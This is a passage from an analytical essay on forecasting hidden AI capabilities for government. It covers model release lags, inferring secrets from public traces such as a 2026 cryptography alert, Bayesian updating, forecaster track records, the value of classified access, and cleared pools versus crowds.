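People who follow the companies closely disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Buck and Anders think it has shrunk, because OpenAI's lead has narrowed so much since ChatGPT that the company probably can't risk holding back a leading model for seven months again. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* likewise starts from the view that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. But AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that laboratories increasingly withhold systems that are considerably ahead of public ones.

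They disagree less about the future. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a project that builds human-level AI to keep it secret longer than today's models, because they will fear competitors, a public backlash and being shut down. Buck and Anders think a company that pulls well ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its research, would face less pressure to release. The case for a shrinking lag depends on close competition, so a forecaster could watch the distance between the top few companies for signs that the lag is about to grow.

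I would not expect the 2026 cases to convince either side, since news of Mythos came quickly and access came slowly.

The gap in capability may not shrink even if the lag does. If the lag and the doubling time both fall from eight months to four, the hidden model is still twice as good as the public one.

### A bomb fuel in the share prices

Trends are little help with a sudden breakthrough that a company keeps secret, so forecasters look for traces of it, meaning side effects that outsiders can see.

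The classic example dates from 1954, when the United States had just tested a new type of hydrogen bomb with a secret fuel. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, listed the materials that the fuel might contain, looked up the companies that produced each one, and compared their share prices. The share price of one lithium producer stood out, and Alchian wrote a memo naming lithium as the fuel. He was right, and the authorities confiscated and destroyed the memo.

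Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014). He found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 48% in the three weeks after the test of 1 March 1954, and 461% over the whole year. Newhard already knew the answer, so his result is less impressive than Alchian's, but it confirms that the share price contained evidence Alchian could find.

Alchian had some advantages that AI forecasters lack. There were only a few candidate materials, investors could buy shares in the companies that made them, and nobody could build the bomb without buying the fuel. Somebody who knew about the orders presumably traded on them. A model can find a flaw in a cipher without anyone making unusual purchases. Even a very large secret project might be hard to spot because, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out, data centres that serve customers look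 much like those that run internal AI agents. The best evidence of a hidden AI capability may come from people hurrying to defend against it.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

That happened in the first week of December 2026. Much of the internet relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, in which each user publishes one number and keeps a related one secret. An attacker who could work out the secret number from the public one could read messages or forge signatures. The common P-256 curve uses 256-bit keys, and cryptographers believed breaking one would take about 2^128 steps, or "128 bits of security". An older system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Post-quantum cryptography relies on other problems, chosen to be hard even for quantum computers.

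On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The problems to avoid included those that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on, according to the extracts in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had received a briefing and that people should assume the warning covered both RSA and elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects these statements and a late-night appeal from eight technology companies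 for the same switch. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

On 3 December, British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) also urged websites to replace their own P-256 keys.

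Finally, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company's researchers, working independently with unreleased models "in recent months", had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Both companies said that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public was in no immediate danger. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Forecasters would need those dates to measure the lag. The companies also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that nobody had said which standards were affected, or whether the discoveries weakened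 them or broke them completely.

### What an outsider could infer

By then an outsider could be almost certain that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography in use, but it was harder to tell which cryptography was affected. On the day of the NSA's warning, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. The agency had told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but not RSA. It had also accepted a widely available combination of old and new methods that it used to advise against, which suggested it was in a great hurry. It had mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computers, so the attack presumably ran on ordinary ones (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*).

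Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and RSA with long keys, so the agency would probably have listed the same algorithms with or without a new attack. This is a good objection to using the list as evidence, but it doesn't explain why the agency changed its advice on combined methods, and that change is the stronger part of Valsorda's argument.

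Rumours then added details. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, described speculation that a new algorithm cut the security of 256-bit curves from 128 bits to about 85 but did not affect RSA. That would make an attack trillions of times easier, but Cook estimated that the energy to break one key would still cost around $100 million, with a rough range of $10 million to $1 billion. If that estimate is right, a government might be able to afford the attack, but an ordinary criminal could not. The rumour fits the official statements well, but this is weak evidence that it is true, because anyone inventing a rumour that week would have made it fit them too.

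Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership, so its price looks like a modern version of Alchian's lithium shares. It fell 11.8% on 3 December to $51,912 while stocks were flat and gold rose, which suggests a cause specific to bitcoin (Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026)). But the traders were reacting to a public warning that forecasters could read for themselves, whereas the lithium price gave Alchian information he could not get elsewhere. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because it included more than $2 billion in forced sales by people who had borrowed to invest. The price also depends on whether bitcoin's loosely organized developers can upgrade its signatures in time, and one analyst called it a "prediction market" on that upgrade (Tangermann's *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (2026)).

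The fall before the NSA's warning is more interesting. By 5 December bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November. Together with the figures for 3 December, this implies that it had lost more than a quarter of its value before the warning. Leaked knowledge could have caused some of that, but so could expectations about interest rates and other risks that markets were following at the time, which The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) mentions. No public evidence settles what caused the fall.

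### Updating on a trace without counting it twice

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a capability exists, given a trace. They start with a prior, the probability before seeing the trace, and ask how much more likely the trace is if the capability exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose that in November a forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI had seriously weakened 256-bit curves. (A higher figure would have been defensible, since *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms, though neither attack affected systems in use.) The forecaster then sees Google's decision about P-256, which is disruptive because websites that depend on those keys will need new certificates. The forecaster thinks the probability of Google doing this is 60% if AI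 has seriously weakened the curves and 10% if it has not, so the decision is six times as likely if AI has weakened them. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by six gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on the same day that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. His source and Google's security team may both have relied on the same government briefing. If they did, this second trace adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay at about 40%. If the forecaster thinks the trace is partly independent and multiplies the odds by 1.5, the probability rises to 50%. An easy mistake is to multiply by six again, as if the trace were fully independent, which raises the probability to 80%. A third trace counted the same way would take it to 96%.

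A forecaster can guard against this by drawing a diagram of who could have told whom. In this case, most of the lines lead back to Anthropic and OpenAI through the US government. int08h observed that P-256 was the only curve people named consistently, but their agreement is weak evidence if they had all read Valsorda's post. The two companies' separate discoveries are a better example of independent evidence, and suggest a third company could find the same weaknesses.

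Public traces can also lower the forecaster's estimate. Hurst reported that after reading the NSA's warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre referred organizations to its existing timetable, under which they should finish the most important work by 2031. If that response is half as likely when the curves are seriously weak as when they are not, the forecaster's probability of a serious weakness falls from 50% to 33%. People who collect alarming signs tend to leave out reassuring ones, so it helps to decide in advance which agencies and companies to watch.

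Companies and governments can also plant false evidence. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggested that a laboratory worried about whistleblowers could regularly release false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one. There is no good evidence that any company has done this, but the possibility is a reason to give more weight to costly actions than to anonymous posts.

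### How well public forecasters have done

A baseline built on public forecasts may also be wrong, because public forecasters have sometimes badly misjudged AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of AI and biological risk based on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the forecasters did not expect that until after 2030, but by the time the institute published the study, tests had shown that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it. The experts' own estimates therefore implied that the risk was already five times their baseline.

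The institute had found a similar error in a tournament it ran in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that level in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

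A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, had better results. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through X or the AI Digest's newsletter. They were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

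| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
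| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The accuracy on FrontierMath slightly overstates the forecasters' skill. OpenAI announced its o3 results while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had a much easier question. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which puzzled Epoch AI. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the test's problems rejected correct solutions, which likely explains the overestimate.

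The forecasters made their largest benchmark error on hacking. Measured in odds, they expected about half of the progress that took place on Cybench. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract attention. This second group misjudged how secretive the companies would be, since the companies willingly reported the capability.

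The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but the biggest miss was again on biology. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give people with basic training meaningful help in making such weapons.

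People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected it later. On this evidence, a forecaster choosing a panel has little reason to prefer either group.

Newer panels should provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will show how their views change and how accurate they are. Many of the questions are about 2030 or later, so the panel's record is still short. The AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, and those forecasts resolve at the end of December.

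Forecasts so far have been both too low and too high, but the serious underestimates include hacking and biology, the two areas that matter most to the minister. The overestimates concern a flawed software test and public anxiety. A forecaster could reasonably set the dates for dangerous capabilities somewhat earlier than a panel's median without also moving up the dates for the resulting harm.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage at finding flaws was less clear. If ability doubles every 4.3 months, a seven-month lead means about three times the expected ability.

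A baseline should allow for jumps of this size. The invented trend line in the table of lags had a standard deviation of six months, so a model has about a 12% chance of arriving at least seven months ahead of schedule. With a standard deviation of only two months, the chance would be about one in 4,000.

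## Whether access to secrets improves forecasts

An adviser who has recorded a forecast based on public information must decide how far to revise it after reading the classified file. The best-known evidence suggests making almost no change, but it is a poor guide to how much the secrets helped. In 2013, a newspaper column reported that outsiders had forecast world events about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. If the same were true of AI, governments could clear far fewer people, but the figure mostly reflects how the two groups combined their forecasts.

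### Where the 30% came from

In 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did best. Its thousands of volunteers worked from public information, and each year it put the most accurate 2% into teams of superforecasters.

The claim first appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepted messages and other secret data. In April 2014, an NPR story on New Hampshire Public Radio applied the figure to the superforecasters, one of whom said she usually just searched Google. The book *Superforecasting* repeats the claim that the project beat analysts with classified data,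 in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*.

The usual evidence is a comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. It covered 139 questions that both the project's volunteers and the ICPM's traders answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best formula for combining forecasts had an average error of 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.23 for the ICPM. Calculated from the unrounded scores, the project's error was 34.7% lower.

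Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. The column therefore can't have relied on the finished comparison. Ignatius may have seen early results or results from the year before.

### Why the gap doesn't measure the value of secrets

The project also ran a prediction market for outsiders, which did about as well as the ICPM, according to the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022). So when both groups used the same method, the outsiders' advantage largely disappeared. This fits an earlier remark quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, about the margin by which superforecasters beat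 the project's own market.

The winning formula combined recent forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then extremized the combined probability, moving it closer to 0% or 100% because each contributor held only part of the evidence. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the ICPM. Nobody has published a test of the formula on the analysts' forecasts, which it might have improved just as much. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019) found that polls combined with good formulas often do at least as well as markets.

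The researchers also chose this formula after seeing the results of about twenty methods, so some of its lead could be luck. They answered that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of its accuracy. One lucky formula is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this doesn't show how much of the result came from the formulas and how much from the people making the forecasts.

The scoring rule may also have helped the volunteers. The comparison averaged each question's score over the days the question was open, which gives forecasters a reason to overstate an event's probability early on. If the event happens on the tenth day, the first day's forecast counts for a tenth of the question's score. If the question stays open for a hundred days and nothing happens, it counts for only a hundredth. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that the event will happen on the tenth day,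 and otherwise expects it not to happen at all, would get the best expected score by saying 53% on the first day. The project rewarded its poll forecasters under this rule. The ICPM's traders earned points under a rule without that flaw, so they weren't trying to do well on the measure used in the comparison.

The comparison also did not test superforecasters against specialists. The formula drew on a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, while the analysts chose which ICPM questions to answer and could pick ones outside their specialty. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on forecasting for government, noted in a comment on the review that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

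Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no one has directly compared superforecasters with analysts, and that imprecise wording on Good Judgment's website added to the confusion. They also cite the tournament's fourth year, when the superforecasters traded in their own market and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the formula's on the same questions. The formula had beaten the ICPM by 34.7% the year before, so a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten it too.

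That seems likely, but the result shows the value of choosing good forecasters, because it compares the best 2% of one group with everyone who took part in the other. A market of the best 2% of analysts, with their access to secrets, might have beaten both groups.

For a government deciding who should get security clearances, the rough tie between the two ordinary markets matters more than the 34.7% figure. Analysts who could read intercepts were only about as accurate as people who could search the web. Either the secrets were irrelevant to most of the questions, or the analysts did not use them well.

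Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, gave evidence for the first explanation in an interview with Levi Maxey of The Cipher Brief, a security news site. People with and without clearances had answered the same questions in the tournament, and for most events their accuracy did not differ significantly. Forecasters using public information did well on elections, unrest, epidemics and economies, which many people take part in and observe. Classified information seemed to make a big difference for a smaller group of events, and Matheny's examples were weapons tests and leaders' decisions in countries that control information tightly.

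An average over all the questions can easily hide a large improvement on a few of them. If access to secrets halved the Brier score on 14 of 139 equally hard questions and had no effect on the rest, the overall score would improve by only about 5%.

Matheny put science and technology, including machine learning, among the subjects where public information works well, since researchers publish papers and file patents. That was reasonable when AI laboratories published most of their research. An unreleased model in 2026 is more like a weapons test, because few people are involved and they may publish nothing for months.

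### When both sides have access

The researchers who turned 41 intelligence reports into 99 ICPM questions instead compared the market with the reports. The people who wrote the reports, the traders and the readers all had clearances, so the study mainly tests ways of using secret information.

Five experienced analysts read the reports, though most questions had only two or three readers. For each question, a reader gave a personal forecast, read the report and stated the probability it implied, adjusted that probability for later news, and then gave a new personal forecast. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports as the analysts read them. Later news explains little of the difference, because the reports' average gap was still 0.394 after readers adjusted for it.

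Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data. Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, calculated these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
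| The same, allowing for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

On this measure, five analysts working alone did about as well as the market before they read the reports. Their scores got worse only when they had to guess what the reports implied. Mandel concluded that the analysts' own opinions heavily contaminated their readings. Analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also produced more accurate readings, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The best analyst's readings had an average score of 0.145 and the worst's 0.362, so the measured accuracy of the reports depended a good deal on who read them.

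The researchers behind the study replied the same year that personal forecasts and readings would correlate even without bias, because both concern the same events. For example, someone who forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies another forecast from a website will have two similar lists, because both will show higher temperatures in summer. To allow for this, the researchers compared each reader's readings with other readers' personal forecasts. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same person. They roughly estimated that bias accounted for about 12% of the variation in the readings. They also argued that a vague report has no single correct probability, so it is fair to score it as its readers understand it.

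The reply deals well with the correlation, and how readers understand a report matters to anyone who has to act on it. But it doesn't rebut Mandel's other finding, that the lone analysts matched the market. The market did beat their first forecasts on the study's original measure, the average gap between forecast and outcome, by 0.302 to 0.371. However, that measure rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a gap of 0.42 if they forecast 70% and only 0.30 if they forecast 100%. Mandel's comparison is better because it uses the Brier score, which doesn't have this problem.

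Mandel listed other reasons why a market might do better than reports. Traders choose their topics, update when they like and find out how they did, whereas analysts answer the questions they are given, on a deadline. A fair trial would put the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on access. If reading a classified report changed the analysts' scores from 0.194 to 0.150, it improved them by 23%. Even so, the updated forecasts were only marginally better than the market's (p = 0.087).

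The 0.150 may be wrong. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355 for those scores. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.357, and 0.355 is possible only if nearly every forecast was close to 0% or 100%. Forecasters who were that certain, and right about 85% of the time, would have improved on most of their first forecasts. But the original study counted 113 forecasts that became more accurate and 91 that became less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures are hard to reconcile, so relying on the 23% would be unwise.

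A smaller result from the same study may be more useful. In 37 cases, a reader's forecast moved away from a report's conclusion after they read it. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of the 37 cases. When readers moved towards the report's conclusion, they became more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. This suggests that the evidence in the reports was more useful than their conclusions. The researchers found the pattern by dividing up their data afterwards, so it needs a proper test. It also fits the view of Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), who studied the ICPM's history and regard crowd forecasting as a complement to intelligence analysis.

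### Trusting a secret because it is secret

Analysts with access might also fail to beat outsiders because they trust the secrets too much. Psychologists use the term "secrecy heuristic" for the tendency to judge information as better because it is secret.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people value information more when it is secret. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, people rated documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council higher when the documents were secret. In the third, people rated a National Security Council document higher when they thought it was secret, and thought better of other people's decisions that relied on secret information. *Do You Wanna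 Know a Secret?*, the researchers' New York Times article about one of the experiments, explains that the subjects read two government policy papers from 1995.

Secrecy had a modest effect on how people rated information in the second experiment of *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013). On a scale from 1 to 11, the average quality rating was 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information. There was also a correlation of 0.41 between how good people thought the information was and how good they thought the decision was, so marking a document secret might improve people's opinion of a policy as well as of the document.

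Even a modest effect could matter if it changed how far people update. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, then reads a report that is twice as likely to exist if it is. The adviser should go up to 33%. If the secrecy stamp on the cover leads the adviser to treat the report as four times as likely instead, the adviser will go up to 50%.

A commenter on Richey's post, signing as Dick Heuer, objected that giving secret information more weight is a bias only if it is no more reliable than public information. Agencies go to great trouble to steal some secrets because they are informative, and a reader who knows nothing else about a document might reasonably take its classification as a good sign. The objection is fair, but another commenter, ctwardy, answered that the habit becomes harmful when agencies classify too much. The same applies to an AI company that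 restricts nearly all its internal documents, since a reader can then infer very little about any one of them from the restriction.

The experiments measured how people rated documents, not how accurately they forecast real events. Ruhl suspects that the heuristic held back the ICPM, but no one has tested this directly. An agency could do so by giving a group of cleared forecasters the same evaluation report, marking it secret for only half of them, and later comparing the two halves' Brier scores. The heuristic is a plausible reason for analysts' poor use of secrets, but the size of its effect is unknown.

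### When the secret is the answer

An intercepted message about a foreign leader's plans is usually only a clue to what will happen, because the leader may still change course. Secret information about an AI model can answer the forecasting question directly. For example, an employee who ran the test last week already knows whether a hidden model can break into a mock corporate network and doesn't need to forecast it.

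The minister's three questions about AI and water companies show how much this changes the value of access. Suppose the adviser starts with the same public forecasts and then learns the result of a perfect test of the hidden model. The forecasts after a pass and after a failure are invented, but they average to the original ones.

| Question | Public forecast | After a pass | After a failure | Expected improvement in Brier score |
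|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the hidden model do it now? | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Will any model be able to by the end of the year? | 75% | 100% | 37.5% | 0.094 |
| Will criminals have the use of one by then? | 15% | 20% | 7.5% | 0.004 |

The last column is the average squared change in the forecast. For the first question, that is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If the forecaster's probabilities are well founded, this average equals the expected improvement in the Brier score from seeing the evidence. The same secret removes all the expected error on the first question, half of it on the second and about 3% on the third.

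Most questions in IARPA's tournament were like the third question. Many people influence an election or a currency, and no single document settles what they will do. The tournament therefore doesn't show that access helps little in answering the first question.

The improvement also depends on the quality of the test. If a pass raises the first forecast to only 85%, because the mock network may have been too easy, and a failure lowers it only to 22.5%, because the testers may have used the model badly, the expected improvement falls from 0.24 to 0.094. An insider who ignores these possible flaws and forecasts 100% after every pass could do worse than an outsider who forecasts 60%.

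### How far ahead company insiders are

People inside AI companies may have less secret information than outsiders imagine. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Buck and Anders tried to estimate how useful that information is. Buck imagined a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know at a future date, and asked how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful as a job at a leading AI company. Buck's median guess was 2.5 months, and company staff Buck asked gave similar answers.

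They argue that an employee sees only one company's secrets, and not all of those. They estimate that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Companies now release most models, or at least publish test results, soon after finishing them. Insiders can also be wrong about capabilities. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than many employees of American companies seem to have expected.

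Insiders had some valuable secrets in the past. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, and knowing them would have helped an outsider predict progress. But Buck and Anders think the biggest advantage of working inside a company today is knowing how it trains models to behave safely and how its managers respond to bad news.

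The 2.5 months is one person's guess about all the information that helps make AI safer, not an estimate for hacking or biology in particular. Buck also hears a lot of gossip from friends at the companies, so a minister's adviser without such friends would gain more from access.

The surprises of 2026 partly support the argument. Insiders were only about a month ahead of the published test results for Mythos, but even a short lead can give them much more knowledge when progress comes in jumps. The model was so far ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws that an outsider who extended the trend in the weeks before the announcement would have made a much bigger error than the short delay suggests.

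The cryptography discoveries fit the argument less well. An outsider who could see 2.5 months ahead would have known in late September that the December warnings were coming, but not how the attacks worked, which the companies may keep secret for years. Buck and Anders are probably right about ordinary test scores, which companies want to publish to attract customers. Their estimate is much less reliable for the findings the minister needs, which companies hold back because they are dangerous.

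They expect the insiders' advantage to grow if AI starts speeding up AI research, partly because more would happen each month. With the time horizon doubling every 4.3 months, a 2.5-month lead means a time horizon 1.5 times as long. If it doubled every month, the same lead would mean one nearly six times as long.

How much 2.5 months matters also depends on what someone can do in that time. A software company that can fix a flaw in two weeks would have more than enough time, but water companies that need a year to replace old equipment would still be about nine months short.

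### A rule for when access matters

Access to secrets matters most when a few people already know the answer or will decide it, when they leave few public traces, and when outsiders won't find out before someone has to act. It matters least when the outcome depends on many people whom anyone can observe. This is close to Matheny's division between weapons tests and elections. For AI, it also matters that the answer may already exist and may become public within weeks.

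An official considering whether to clear someone can list what the file might contain, then estimate how likely each version is and what forecast would follow from it. The squared change from the current forecast, averaged across the versions according to their likelihood, gives the expected value of access. This method is rough, but it requires the official to name a possible finding that would change the forecast. The official can also use it to decide where to spend money first. Matheny mentioned an unclassified finding that open sources cost less than a tenth as much as classified ones per citation in intelligence products.

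Access to secrets helps most with one of the five power-grid questions, whether a model exists that could pass the novice trial, because a secret trial may already have answered it. For the question of whether an independent evaluator has published a result, calling the few evaluators who can run the test would help more than an intelligence briefing. Whether anyone can download such a model depends on many developers, so knowing one company's private plans would usually change the forecast only slightly.

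The rule needs a correction for rare disasters. The forecast for a power cut caused by an AI-assisted attack was 1%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the intercepts contain a real plan. Finding one would raise the forecast to 6%, and finding none would lower it to about 0.4%. The expected improvement in the Brier score is only 0.0003, far less than for the other questions. But if the minister would order emergency work at 5%, reading the intercepts has a 10% chance of changing the decision. For harms of this size, an official should grant access whenever a plausible finding would push the forecast past the point where somebody would act, even if the gain in accuracy is too small to measure.

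## Choosing between a small cleared pool and a broad crowd

The minister could put a question to a small pool of forecasters cleared to see the restricted evidence, or to a broad crowd of perhaps a thousand people who use only public information. The cleared pool knows more, but its members tend to think alike. A short formula for the error of an averaged forecast helps to decide whether the extra knowledge or the similar thinking matters more for a given question.

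### What averaging can remove

Suppose n people each state a probability and someone averages their answers. The expected squared error of the average is

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Here "error" means the gap between the average and the probability that a person with all the evidence would state. (The Brier score adds the luck of the outcome on top.) The letters mean the following:

- b is the bias that all the members share. If nobody in the crowd knows that a hidden model has passed a hacking test, nearly everyone's forecast will be too low, and so will the average.
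- σ is the spread of individual errors, or how far a typical member strays from the group's shared bias.
- ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

Only the last term shrinks as more people join. Ueda and Nakano published the general formula in 1996, and *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, restates it. The version here assumes that every member has the same bias and spread, and that every pair has the same correlation.

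The table compares an invented cleared pool of 12 (b = 0.05, σ = 0.20, ρ = 0.5) with an invented crowd of 1,000 (σ = 0.25, ρ = 0.3). The crowd's bias, b, is 0.12 if it lacks a key fact and 0.05 if the secret matters little.

| Group | b² | ρσ² | (1 − ρ)σ²/n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared pool of 12 | 0.0025 | 0.0200 | 0.0017 | 0.024 |
| Crowd of 1,000, missing a key fact | 0.0144 | 0.0188 | 0.00004 | 0.033 |
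| Crowd of 1,000, secret matters little | 0.0025 | 0.0188 | 0.00004 | 0.021 |

With these numbers, the minister should prefer the pool if lacking the secret would bias the crowd's average forecast by more than about seven percentage points (0.07), and the crowd otherwise.

The crowd gains little accuracy from its size. A thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are only as accurate together as 3.3 people whose errors have the same spread but are uncorrelated. Doubling the cleared pool from 12 people to 24 would cut its error by less than 0.001. Keeping it at 12 but choosing people with more varied backgrounds would cut the error by almost 0.004 if the correlation between their errors fell to 0.4.

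An agency could measure some of these quantities. It knows n, and the disagreement among forecasters on a question gives an estimate of (1 − ρ)σ². Shared errors are harder to measure because they show up only after questions resolve. Suppose a crowd's forecasts on 50 past questions average 30%, and 21 of the events (42%) happen. The crowd's bias seems to be 0.12, but chance alone would typically move that figure by about 0.07, which is as large as the break-even bias. The agency also can't learn from past questions how much a new secret matters, so somebody has to judge that.

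The value of b may not be small for a public crowd. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Better forecasters or more of them

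If the last term is tiny for any group of more than a dozen or so, better people should beat more people. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project's fourth year in IARPA's tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared the project's superforecasters with a crowd of ordinary volunteers three times as large, on the same 136 questions. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2:

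| System | Superforecasters | Ordinary volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction poll | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Prediction market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |

Overall, the small groups were 21% more accurate. The choice between a poll and a market made no significant difference.

The researchers then tried using only some of the superforecasters' ten teams. A plain average of all ten teams scored 0.166, and one of just two teams, or about 26 people, scored 0.176. More than 300 ordinary volunteers, averaged the same way, scored 0.228. Dropping over a hundred superforecasters therefore worsened the score by 0.010, while replacing the remaining 26 with a crowd more than ten times as large worsened it by a further 0.052.

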